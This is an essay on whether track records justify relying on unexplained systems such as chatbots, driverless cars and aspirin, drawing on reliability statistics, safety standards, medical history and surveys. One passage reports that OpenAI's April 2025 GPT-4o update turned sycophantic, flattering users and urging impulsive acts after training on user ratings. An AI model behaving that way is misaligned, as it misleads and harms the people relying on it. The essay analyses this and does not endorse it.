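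They assumed that failures arrive at a constant average rate λ, and that the tester starts with no idea what λ is, which here amounts to treating all rates as equally likely. A program with rate λ has a chance of e^(−λt₀) of surviving the test, so a clean test makes high rates less credible in that proportion. Averaging the chance of surviving a further t over all the rates, with those weights, gives

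P(no failure for a further t) = ∫ t₀ e^(−λt₀) e^(−λt) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has only even odds of running for another 1,000 without failure. Its chance is 91% for the next 100 hours and 9% for the next 10,000.

The same reasoning works for questions instead of hours. After 200 right answers, the chance that the next one is right is 201/202, or 99.5%, but the chance that the next 200 are all right is only about 50%. The plumber mostly sees the 99.5% chance because he asks one question at a time, but a company that gives the same chatbot to thousands of customers has to worry about the chance of getting a long run of answers all right.

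The usual requirement for aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A tester with no other evidence would have to watch a system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds that it would run for another billion without failure. A tester who already had strong grounds for confidence could watch for less time, but nearly all the confidence would have to come from those grounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure must essentially have believed in the million from the start. They think such a belief can come from a simple design, a well-tested theory or a long series of small changes to a trusted product, but that none of these is enough for complex software.

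Finding and fixing faults improves a system's reliability less and less as it goes on. In one military-style command and control system, after 6,380 units of running time, testers had seen 40 failures and the expected time to the next was 289 units. By the 130th failure, they had run the system for nearly twelve times as long, but the expected time to the next failure had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054 units. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause them. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

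### Miles without a death

Driverless cars are a good test of what a record can show, because crashes are hard to miss and people have counted human crashes for decades. In 2013, US roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. By the rule of three, the distance is 3 divided by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

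That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for two harder tasks, and for injuries and crashes as well as deaths.

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
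| The rate itself, to within 20%, if it is about the same as for human drivers | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is in fact 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In 2016 these distances looked out of reach because Google's test cars had driven only 1.3 million miles. By June 2026 their successors at Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in the first cell. But according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo may well not have been at fault, but the human death rate also includes people hit by drivers who weren't at fault. Waymo acknowledges that it still has too few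 miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

For more common harms, the record is already strong. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a similar reduction, 81%, over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). They also found that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes of all kinds than human drivers in three of the four cities studied, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

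Given this record, somebody could reasonably get into a driverless taxi without knowing how the software decides when to brake. Experience can justify trust here because people recorded the miles and the crashes, and because the cars did much the same job from one mile to the next. For most uses of chatbots, nobody keeps a comparable record, and the tasks vary more.

### When the system changes

A record of past success is evidence about the system that produced it. If developers replace that system, the record is evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two systems are similar. Waymo combines miles from many software releases to get a large enough sample, but it decides whether to approve each new release by testing it separately against a list of safety criteria.

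Developers also change chatbots often, sometimes without telling anybody. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

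The update had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover areas such as maths, coding and conversation. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, how they used it, and which answers they preferred in side-by-side comparisons. A few expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It finished the release on a Friday, realised by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

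Someone who had used GPT-4o happily for eleven months had a good record with a model that had been replaced. They would have had trouble finding this out, since OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The user test is an even stronger reason not to infer quality from popularity. OpenAI made that inference under good conditions, comparing the versions directly with real users, and still chose the worse model because people like being agreed with.

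Wide use did expose the problem within days, after the formal tests had missed it, but by then everybody had the new version.

A good history of updates wouldn't have helped much either. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a method of development by its past products. If a method has succeeded in all n past attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose first five updates all went well would have a one in seven chance of spoiling the sixth. The estimate is pessimistic for a company that knows a lot about its own product, but five is a small number of trials.

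### When the uses change

The plumber's 200 questions were mostly about his van, his tools and his receipts. If he takes on an apprentice and starts asking about payroll, he has no record on that subject, and the rule of three gives no bound. His record on the old subjects is also weaker than it looks, because the 1.5% bound assumes 200 independent tests. Once the chatbot has the right rule for van expenses, it will probably get most questions about them right. If the 200 questions tested only a dozen different things, the bound rises to about 25%.

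Littlewood and Strigini point out that software's reliability always depends on the conditions in which people use it. The same operating system can be dependable at one site and crash constantly at another, and they knew of no way to calculate one rate from the other. A bridge that can carry a forty-tonne lorry can also carry a van, so engineers can build in a margin of strength and test the bridge under a heavier load than it will ever meet. Software often fails because of an unusual combination of inputs rather than an excessive load, so there may be no equivalent test for it. Similarly, a chatbot that correctly answers a hard question about capital allowances may still get an easy one about parking wrong.

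An engineer in the mailing-list discussion *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* imagined a program with a fatal fault that neither the tests nor normal operating conditions ever trigger. He argued that a million hours of such operation would show no more than a thousand, because the fault would still be there. He is right that no number of hours under the same conditions can show what will happen when they change, as the engineers of Ariane 5 discovered when they reused a module from Ariane 4. But he goes too far, because a million hours without failure are excellent evidence that the program will keep working if the conditions really do stay the same.

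### Errors nobody notices

The calculations so far assume that the user knows which answers were wrong. A crash is obvious, but a wrong tax answer looks just like a right one. Suppose that 10% of the chatbot's answers are wrong and that the plumber catches 30% of the errors. Out of 200 answers, 20 are wrong. He notices six of them and acts on the other fourteen. To him the tool appears to fail 3% of the time:

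apparent failure rate = true failure rate × share of errors noticed = 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

He could calculate the true rate by dividing 3% by 30%, but he doesn't know the 30%. To find it, somebody would have to check a sample of the answers he thought were fine.

This also weakens the rule of three, since a clean record means only that he noticed no errors. If he catches 30% of errors, 200 uses with no noticed errors give an upper bound of 5% on the true failure rate, rather than 1.5%. If he catches only 5%, the bound rises to 30%. People probably catch the fewest errors on the subjects they know least about, and they often ask about those subjects.

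The share of errors that people notice can also differ between tools. A clumsy chatbot might get 5% of answers wrong but make such silly mistakes that users spot 80% of them, so it appears to fail 4% of the time. A smoother chatbot might get 10% wrong but appear to fail only 3% of the time, because users spot just 30% of its mistakes. A user who tried both would prefer the smoother one, even though it is wrong twice as often. More polished answers can therefore improve a tool's reputation without making it more accurate. Only experiments can show how people revise their trust after good and bad experiences, but even a perfectly rational user would be misled by this record.

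Putting each question to a second chatbot should help the plumber catch somewhat more errors. Engineers have tried something similar by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the outputs. Littlewood and Strigini report that this improved reliability, but by much less than if the programs had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Similarly, two chatbots that learned from much the same text may both have picked up the same outdated mileage rate.

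In principle, the combined experience of hundreds of millions of people could make up for what each of them misses. If all their uses were known to be free of errors, the rule of three would give a tiny upper bound on the error rate. But somebody would have to collect the errors, which is hard even for car crashes. US regulators require companies to report crashes of driverless vehicles, but IIHS researchers still had to remove hundreds of duplicate records before they could use the reports. They judged that only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes were serious enough that an ordinary driver would have reported them to the police. Human drivers fail to report about half of all their crashes. Nobody keeps a similar record of people who claimed the wrong tax deduction because a chatbot told them to.

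### What an explanation adds

All these problems arise because a record covers only cases that have already happened. An explanation can also cover new cases, so once the plumber knew why his mileage rate was out of date, he could expect pension figures to be out of date too. OpenAI's early explanation of the GPT-4o problem is useful in the same way. OpenAI believed it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward for answers that users rated highly. Users sometimes rate agreeable answers highly, and OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. If this is right, developers have a reason to expect trouble from the next model they train heavily on user ratings, even before anyone has used it.

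A case from medicine shows how an excellent record can mislead. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predict which pneumonia patients are likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they were treated so aggressively that they died less often than other patients.

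The network had found a true pattern. Checking its predictions against more patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed it, because asthma patients there did survive more often. But if a hospital had used the predictions to decide who could safely go home, it would have sent asthma patients away from the treatment that was keeping them alive, and the predictions would have started to fail. Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model whose workings they could read, so that they could see and correct the weight it gave to asthma.

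The philosopher Alex John London replies that people misread the prediction. The data recorded how often patients died under standard care, and the network predicted that correctly. The prediction looks biased only to someone who reads it as the risk of death before treatment. It could help find patients who still do badly under standard care and might need more. London adds that if the data had included each patient's treatment, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He would therefore keep the accurate model, test it on the exact decision doctors want it for, and forbid them to use it for anything else. He also warns that people may be tempted to treat an association as a cause when they can read the model.

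London is right about the network, but his remedy still relies on an explanation. Someone had to know how hospitals treat asthma to see which question the data could be used to answer. A person can know this without understanding how the network works inside, but a readable model makes it much easier to notice that there is something to explain. London's rule is also hard to apply to chatbots, because people use them for so many different decisions.

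Explanations can be wrong, so they need testing too. As Littlewood and Strigini note, even a mathematical proof that a program is correct covers only a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the real surroundings may differ.

### Proven in use

Safety engineers have written rules for when a good record should count into technical standards. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. ISO 26262 is its counterpart for road vehicles. Both allow a "proven in use" argument, in which a company justifies an existing component partly by its history in the field. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* lists similar arguments from other industries, under names such as "prior use" and "relevant service experience".

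IEC 61508 sets conditions that closely match the assumptions above:

| Condition for counting operating experience | A typical consumer chatbot |
|---|---|
| The component has a documented and stable operating history | Users rarely keep one |
| Nobody made significant design changes during that time | Developers update the model, sometimes unannounced |
| The new operating conditions match the old ones | People keep asking about new subjects |
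| The company records, classifies and investigates failures | Users miss many errors and report few of those they notice |

The 61508 Association's *Technical Guide Proven in Use* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding". At a minimum, a company needs a formal system for collecting failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones. If the earlier conditions of use differed in any way from the new ones, the company must also supply analysis and tests to cover the difference, according to Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software that was not*. Even with a good history, the company must still show how the system behaves when it detects a fault. For cars, ISO's (2012) worked example first defines exactly which component the argument is about, then analyses what has changed and sets target values for the record to meet.

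Showing that a system is reliable from its record alone can take an enormous amount of experience. For continuously operating functions, IEC 61508 allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at its lowest safety level and less than one per 100 million hours at its highest. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300,000 failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that it meets the lowest level, or about 34 devices running for a year. The highest level would take about 300 million hours, or about 34,000 devices running for a year.

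A business could meet a modest version of these conditions with a language model by keeping the model fixed, using it only for one task, such as sorting customers' emails, and having a competent person check a random sample of the results. If 300 checked results contained no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1%, which would justify the business's confidence without any explanation of the network. The business would have to repeat the checks whenever it changed the model or the task.

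When no record could be long enough to show that software is sufficiently reliable, engineers can design the system to depend on it less. Littlewood and Strigini describe British guidelines for nuclear power that let nobody assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Designers who needed a lower failure rate had to add separate safety mechanisms. The plumber can similarly depend less on AI by reading the official guidance before he acts on an answer that could cost him a lot of money.

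## Medicines and machines relied on before they were explained

Doctors had been prescribing aspirin since 1899, but nobody explained how it worked until 1971. People who defend the use of unexplained AI often cite aspirin, along with lithium, general anaesthesia and the steam engine. In each case, something other than an explanation made reliance reasonable, or at least less dangerous.

### Aspirin

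In 1763 Edward Stone, an English clergyman, reported to the Royal Society that powdered willow bark relieved fevers. *From plant extract to molecular panacea* (Wood, 2015) says Stone had noticed that the bark tasted as bitter as Peruvian bark, an established treatment for malaria. He also believed that remedies grow near the causes of diseases, and willows grow in damp ground. Both reasons were poor. Peruvian bark contains quinine, which kills the malaria parasite, whereas willow bark contains salicylates, which only reduce the fever.

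His testing was better than his theory. He took 20 grains of the powder himself, raised the dose when nothing bad happened, and over five years gave it to about 50 people. All recovered except a few whose fevers returned every fourth day, and those fevers went away when he added some Peruvian bark. He had no untreated patients for comparison, so some of the people who recovered might have got better anyway.

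According to *Novel Applications of NSAIDs*, chemists at Bayer made a pure, stable form of aspirin in 1897, and the company's research director tested it on animals before it went on sale. For the next seventy years, doctors knew what dose to give and what it did for pain, fever and inflammation, but not how it worked. During those years, a doctor named Lawrence Craven reported that aspirin might prevent heart attacks and strokes, and cause bleeding. *Advances in Our Understanding of “Resistance” to Antiplatelet Agents* describes his reports as forerunners of large randomised trials.

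In 1971 John Vane and his colleagues showed that aspirin blocks enzymes that the body uses to make prostaglandins, a family of chemical signals involved in pain and inflammation. Researchers soon found that the same enzymes help make two substances with opposite effects on the blood. Platelets produce thromboxane, which promotes clots, and the lining of blood vessels produces prostacyclin, which prevents them. Aspirin disables the platelets' enzyme permanently. Platelets can't make more of it because they have no nucleus, but the cells of the lining can. A small dose therefore suppresses thromboxane and mostly spares prostacyclin. *The Road to Low-Dose Aspirin Therapy for the Prevention of Preeclampsia* explains that this gave doctors a rationale for using low doses against heart attacks.

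The explanation also made it possible to design new painkillers, but it did not make them safe. Researchers discovered that the enzyme comes in two forms, one present in the stomach lining and the other mainly in inflamed tissue. Chemists designed drugs to fit a cleft that only the second form has, hoping to relieve pain without making the stomach bleed. The new drugs were easier on the stomach, but they caused heart attacks and strokes, probably because they suppressed prostacyclin and left thromboxane alone. Most of them came off the market.

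### Lithium and anaesthesia

In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium salts calmed patients with mania. Trials have shown that lithium helps stabilise mood, and doctors still prescribe it, though nobody can fully explain why it works. A useful dose is not far below a poisonous one, so doctors regularly measure the level in each patient's blood and adjust the dose. A full explanation of how lithium works might let chemists separate the benefit from the toxicity.

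Surgeons in Boston demonstrated ether in public in 1846, and, as Heidari and Mohseni note, doctors then used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works. They relied on a trained person who stayed with the patient, watched the breathing and pulse, and changed the dose from minute to minute. In the 1960s anaesthetists began to measure an anaesthetic's strength by the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients do not move when the surgeon cuts, which requires no knowledge of the mechanism. Researchers have since identified proteins in nerve cells on which many anaesthetics act, which gives chemists targets for new ones, but an anaesthetist still stays to monitor the patient throughout the operation.

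A wrong dose is also much easier to notice than a wrong tax answer, because the patient stirs or stops breathing.

### Steam engines

The engineers who worked on the first successful steam engine, of 1712, partly understood it. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) describes how new knowledge of air pressure and vacuums helped them improve it. But nobody had a general theory of how heat becomes work until about 1850. Engineers compared engines by the work they did per bushel of coal, so they could tell which engine was better but couldn't work out how much better an engine could get.

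Thermodynamics supplied the limit. The largest share of its heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

where the temperatures are those at which the engine gives off and takes in heat, measured from absolute zero. An engine working between 150°C and 40°C can't exceed 1 − 313/423, or 26%, however well its builders make it. If the hot side were at 600°C, the limit would be 64%. Engineers could now see that they needed more heat, and that steam was an awkward way to get it, because very hot steam creates enormous pressure. But Technics History's *Twilight of the Steam Age, Part 1* (2024) adds that some engineers who had only half absorbed the theory thought the heat used to evaporate water was wasted, and went down dead ends trying to avoid it. Others used the theory well. According to the energy blog MasterResource, Charles Parsons's steam turbine and Rudolf Diesel's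 engine both came from a deliberate pursuit of theory.

Even an engineer who knew all this could have a boiler burst. By 1838 exploding engines on steamboats had killed more than 2,000 Americans, according to *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*. Congress passed a weak safety law that year and a stronger one in 1852, after seven explosions had killed more than 700 people in eight months. *Steamboat Act of 1852* describes how the new law set standards for boilers, safety valves and operating pressures, and created a licensing system run by civilian inspectors. An engineer's licence was valid for only a year, as Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* shows. The government also introduced a controversial patented safety guard, which practical engineers seem to have resisted, judging by the title of Bernhardt (2008), *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion*.

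*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* compares explosions and deaths with the amount of steamboat traffic. Explosions fell sharply after the 1852 law, though not after the 1838 one. But travel had been getting safer per mile from the beginning, and the study suggests that government research on boilers may have helped more than the rules did. If so, finding out why boilers burst did a good deal to protect passengers, who never learned the reason themselves.

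### Why unexplained techniques are hard to improve

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, distinguishes instructions for doing something from knowledge of the natural regularities that make the instructions work. He calls this knowledge a technique's epistemic base, and it is what these techniques lacked. The base can be so narrow that people know only that the technique works, as Mokyr explains in *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*.

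A practice can work even if the belief behind it is false. People drained swamps because they thought bad air caused malaria, and this helped because the mosquitoes that actually spread the disease breed there. Stone's belief about where remedies grow was also false, but it too led to a useful result.

A technique can work well for people who don't know why it works, but they can't tell which changes would improve it. They have to try changes one by one, including some that could never succeed. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy, which later chemists knew enough to avoid. Failures are hard to fix for the same reason. When willow bark failed on the fevers that returned every fourth day, Stone could not tell whether the bark, the dose or the disease was to blame, and although he found a fix, he could not have predicted when he would need it again.

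Extending a technique to new uses is more difficult when nobody knows why it works. In *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?* (2002), Mokyr gives the example of a way of hardening aluminium that Alfred Wilm discovered by accident in 1909. After being heated and suddenly cooled, the metal kept getting harder for about a week, and nobody knew why. Aircraft makers came to depend on the method anyway. Electron microscopes eventually helped researchers see that tiny particles formed inside the metal and strengthened it, and metallurgists then used the same principle to strengthen many other alloys.

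An explanation can also persuade people to adopt something that works. In the 19th century the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died if doctors washed their hands, but he could not explain why. The Nobel Prize paper suggests that his ideas might have had an impact earlier if he could have proved that handwashing killed dangerous bacteria. His colleagues resisted the practice, a case of under-reliance that led to avoidable deaths.

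Mokyr points out that neither the doctor who prescribes aspirin nor the patient who takes it has to study prostaglandins, but a chemist who wants a painkiller with fewer side effects may have to. For Mokyr, the important questions are whether somebody in the society has the knowledge and how easily others can get it from them. This resembles Hardwig's view of experts, but Mokyr is interested in what a society can do with the knowledge rather than whether a layman's belief is justified.

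Since the Industrial Revolution, people have often adopted a technique first and studied it later because they were using it. AI's popularity could likewise bring in money for research into how it works. That is a reason to hope that people will come to understand AI, but it isn't evidence that they already do.

### London's argument for results over explanations

London, the philosopher who defended the accurate pneumonia model, used aspirin and lithium in 2019 to argue that doctors should not insist on AI they can understand. He began with Aristotle, who observed that practitioners with experience but no theory often do better than people who know only theory. A theorist who knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean can't help anybody, while a practitioner who knows that chicken is good for his patients can. Ideally a doctor would have both kinds of knowledge, but when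 that isn't possible, Aristotle preferred knowledge of the particular case, because it matters more for acting successfully.

London accepts that a structural engineer should be able to explain why a bridge will stand, since engineers know the relevant causes well. Doctors, by contrast, often don't know exactly how a disease develops or how a treatment affects it, and their theories are poor guides to what will work. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and about half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it. They got more cancer than the comparison group, and more of them died.

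Doctors can harm patients for decades when they are confident in a wrong explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more tissue than other operations for breast cancer, because they believed that removing as much as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials showed that they were wrong. Because of a theory about how cancer drugs work, doctors also gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of the women's own bone marrow. The treatment made the women suffer, and the theory behind it turned out to be false.

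London adds that doctors' reasoning is often opaque. A patient may be older or sicker than anyone in a drug's trial, and the doctor must judge whether the result still applies. That judgment draws on associations from years of practice that the doctor may not be able to spell out, and an equally good doctor might decide differently. The accuracy of an AI system is at least easy to measure. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice", unless there is concrete assurance that patients benefit in some other way.

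London's examples show that an explanation is no substitute for a test, since the surgeons had a plausible theory but had not checked it properly. The history of aspirin suggests that a correct explanation adds a lot to a good test, and his examples don't show otherwise. His argument requires only that explanations can't replace testing. Besides the task-specific testing he recommended for the pneumonia model, he wants developers to compare medical AI with ordinary care, measure what happens to patients, and keep checking it afterwards. His argument therefore doesn't support citing aspirin to defend an AI system that nobody has tested in this way.

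### What doctors owe their patients

One objection to the lithium comparison is that it confuses not knowing how a treatment works with not knowing why it was chosen. A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it acts on the brain, but she knows why she is recommending it to this patient. His moods are unstable, he resembles the people in the trials, and she can look up how often they improved. If an opaque system chose the treatment, she might not know which facts about him led to that choice.

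The objection is partly ethical, since doctors owe patients reasons. A patient who doubts a frightening diagnosis may refuse treatment until someone explains how the doctor reached it. Another may prefer a shorter life with less pain, but he can't choose that if the system has already made the choice without his knowledge. Patients are also more likely to persist with an unpleasant treatment if somebody has answered their questions. The objection doesn't apply if the doctor can check an opaque system's suggestion herself, as a writer checks a spelling correction, or if the patient is so ill that there is little to lose.

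These are good reasons not to let an opaque system choose treatments on its own, but they are weaker against a system that has passed a trial and only reads scans. The doctor can tell the patient what kinds of people that system was tested on and how often it was right, which is similar to what she can say about lithium.

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) concede that the comparison with unexplained drugs is a powerful argument against refusing all opaque AI. But they argue that doctors could accept opaque systems and still have reason to prefer ones they can understand, because a more accurate system doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. Its effect depends on what doctors do with its answers, and people are more inclined to reject advice from a system that seems opaque to them, even if the system has a good record.

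Suppose that doctors alone make the right diagnosis 80% of the time. An opaque system is right 95% of the time, but they follow it in only half of cases. A readable one is right 92% of the time, and they follow it in 90% of cases. If the cases in which they follow the system are no easier or harder than the rest, then

opaque: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%

readable: 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.8%

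The less accurate system produces more correct diagnoses. The figures are invented, but they show how London's preference for accuracy could cost lives too.

Hatherley and colleagues also point out that doctors don't always need the most accurate system. In one study, some pathologists wanted the AI only to draw their attention to suspicious areas of an image, which they would then judge themselves. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that readable models can often be as accurate as opaque ones, especially on structured data such as medical records, and that people who can read a model can find its mistakes and improve it. Hatherley and colleagues are less hopeful about adding explanations to an opaque model afterwards, because these only approximate what the model does.

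Much of this disagreement is about facts, which the example of aspirin cannot settle. If doctors became used to opaque systems and followed them more often, the sums above would change in London's favour. A readable system could also do harm if its explanations made doctors more willing to follow it when it was wrong.

### How far AI resembles these cases

The comparison with medicine works much better for some AI systems than for others.

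| | Aspirin in 1960 | A diagnostic AI that passed a trial and has not changed since | A consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it stay the same? | Yes | Yes | No, developers keep updating it |
| What do people use it for? | Mostly pain, fever and inflammation | One kind of diagnosis | Almost anything they can type |
| What is the evidence that it works? | Animal tests and long experience with patients | A trial against ordinary care | Developers' tests and users' own impressions |
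| Can any expert fully explain it? | No | No | No |

The chatbot resembles aspirin most closely in the last row, which people usually have in mind when they compare the two. But it was reasonable to rely on aspirin because of the properties in the other rows. A tablet today contains the same molecule as one from 1960, so what doctors learned then still applies. The plumber can't assume that lessons from last year's chatbot still apply.

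A narrow use also limits the harm. In the discussion under *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work*, one commenter pointed out that a drug endangers only people who take it. The plumber's chatbot can harm people who have never opened it, such as an apprentice who is underpaid because it gave the plumber the wrong payroll rule.

The plumber's 200 good answers are evidence about as strong as Craven's reports on aspirin and heart attacks. Both suggest that testing is worthwhile. Doctors were right not to rely on Craven's impressions alone, because patients who take a pill and stay well might have stayed well without it.

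Another commenter in the same discussion argued that a lack of detailed understanding need not be alarming. Nobody can trace every swirl in a rocket's exhaust, but engineers control the exhaust by changing the rocket, and developers can similarly control a model by changing its training. Training does shape models in many predictable ways. But engineers can use equations for gas flow to calculate roughly what a new nozzle will do before they build it, while developers have much less to go on when they try to predict how a change in training will affect a particular answer.

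People have tended to put someone in charge of dangerous things they relied on but did not fully understand. An anaesthetist watches the patient, and steamboat engineers needed a licence after 1852. But a plumber who consults a chatbot because he doesn't know the answer is the only person overseeing it.

Aspirin shows that widespread use of something doesn't prove that anyone understands it. Millions of people relied on it for more than seventy years before any expert could explain how it worked. Many of them were reasonable to do so, since doctors had good evidence that it relieved pain at a known dose.

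But this doesn't show that other unexplained things are safe. Aspirin, lithium and ether are famous because they worked, and many more unexplained remedies harmed the people who relied on them. For centuries doctors bled their patients, on the theory that illness came from an imbalance of bodily fluids. Bleeding was still more popular than Stone's bark when he was testing it, and he took care to report that nobody had bled his patients first.

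## Surveys of who uses AI and what they know about it

If people who use AI tend to understand it, users should answer questions about how it works better than non-users do. Pollsters can check this by asking the same people whether they use AI and how it works. They can also ask whether users trust it.

### How many people use AI

In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 49% of US adults said they use chatbots, but only 24% said they use one daily, including 4% who do so almost constantly. Pew recruits its survey panel by randomly sampling home addresses.

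Use had risen from 33% in 2024, but Pew Research Center's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026) notes that the question changed in between. Pew previously asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, so even a single try would have counted as use. The new wording is therefore unlikely to explain the rise.

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 Elon University poll in which 65% of US adults said they had used a large language model in the past week. That is more than the share in Pew's survey who use chatbots at all. The polls may have reached different kinds of people, or people may have counted different things as use. Some people are unsure what to count, and 10% in Pew's survey didn't know whether they read AI summaries of search results. All these figures are based on what people say they do rather than on records of their use.

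### Whether users trust it

Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* found that in August 2025, 53% of people who had seen AI search summaries had at least some trust in the information, but only 6% trusted it a lot. Another 46% had little or no trust in it. Six months later, 60% of all adults told Pew they read the summaries. If trust had stayed the same, some of these readers must have had little or no trust in the summaries, even if every adult had seen one by then.

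Chatbot use has also grown despite widespread worry about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Almost all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023. The share has stayed near 50% since, while chatbot use has grown by about half. Young adults use chatbots the most and are also the most pessimistic about AI. Two thirds of those under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of people over 64, yet 48% of those under 30 expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 or over.

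A person can trust AI and still have concerns about it. The plumber could trust a chatbot's answers about tax and still worry that AI will leave his apprentice without a job. Search Engine Journal's *Your Audience Uses AI But Doesn’t Trust It* (2026) describes a survey by the polling company YouGov that asked about more specific concerns. Of US adults, 89% had at least one concern about using AI, and 46% worried about whether its answers were accurate. Among people with a concern, 55% used AI every week, compared with 61% of people with none. Because these rates are so similar, weekly use is weak evidence of whether a person is worried. Learning that somebody uses AI every week should raise the estimated chance that they have no concerns from 11% to about 12%.

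General opinions of AI differ much more between users and non-users. YouGov also asked whether AI's effect on society had been mostly positive or mostly negative:

| How often people use AI | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| At least weekly | 52% | 22% |
| At least monthly, but not weekly | 25% | 42% |
| Less than monthly | 10% | 61% |
| Never | 6% | 75% |

YouGov's analyst noted that the data cannot show whether using AI makes people more positive about it or positive people are more likely to start using it. A job that requires AI might also lead people both to use it and to view it more positively, if the job exposes them to the more successful uses. The Pew figures are weak evidence against a large effect of use on opinion, because the public has not become less concerned since 2024, despite millions of new users. But bad news about AI over the same period could have cancelled out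 such an effect.

Distrust does keep some people from using chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026) asked people who never use them about five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, not trusting chatbots to be accurate for 45%, and not knowing how to use one, which is a lack of functional understanding, for 29%. Pew did not ask whether not knowing how chatbots work was a reason.

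### Software developers

Software developers use AI heavily and know more about computers than most people. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), based on answers from more than 49,000 developers, reported that their trust in AI fell even as their use of it rose. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* (2025), the share who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% to 84% in a year, while the share who trusted the accuracy of the output fell from 43% to 33%. About 47% used the tools every day, so even if everyone who trusted the output was a daily user, about one developer in seven used AI daily without trusting its accuracy.

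The 2026 survey received 30,903 responses. According to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026), almost half of the developers said they trust AI when they can easily verify its work, but only 6.6% trust it for important decisions. About 66% use coding assistants or agents, which can carry out several steps of a programming job on their own.

Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow's respondents choose to take part and are not a random sample. The exact percentages may therefore be wrong for developers in general, and some of the fall in trust could be due to a change in who volunteered.

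Developers can run AI output to see whether it works, which the plumber usually can't do. Using a tool they distrust is sensible if they check what it produces. In TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, Stack Overflow's chief executive calls developers' scepticism a "critical safeguard".

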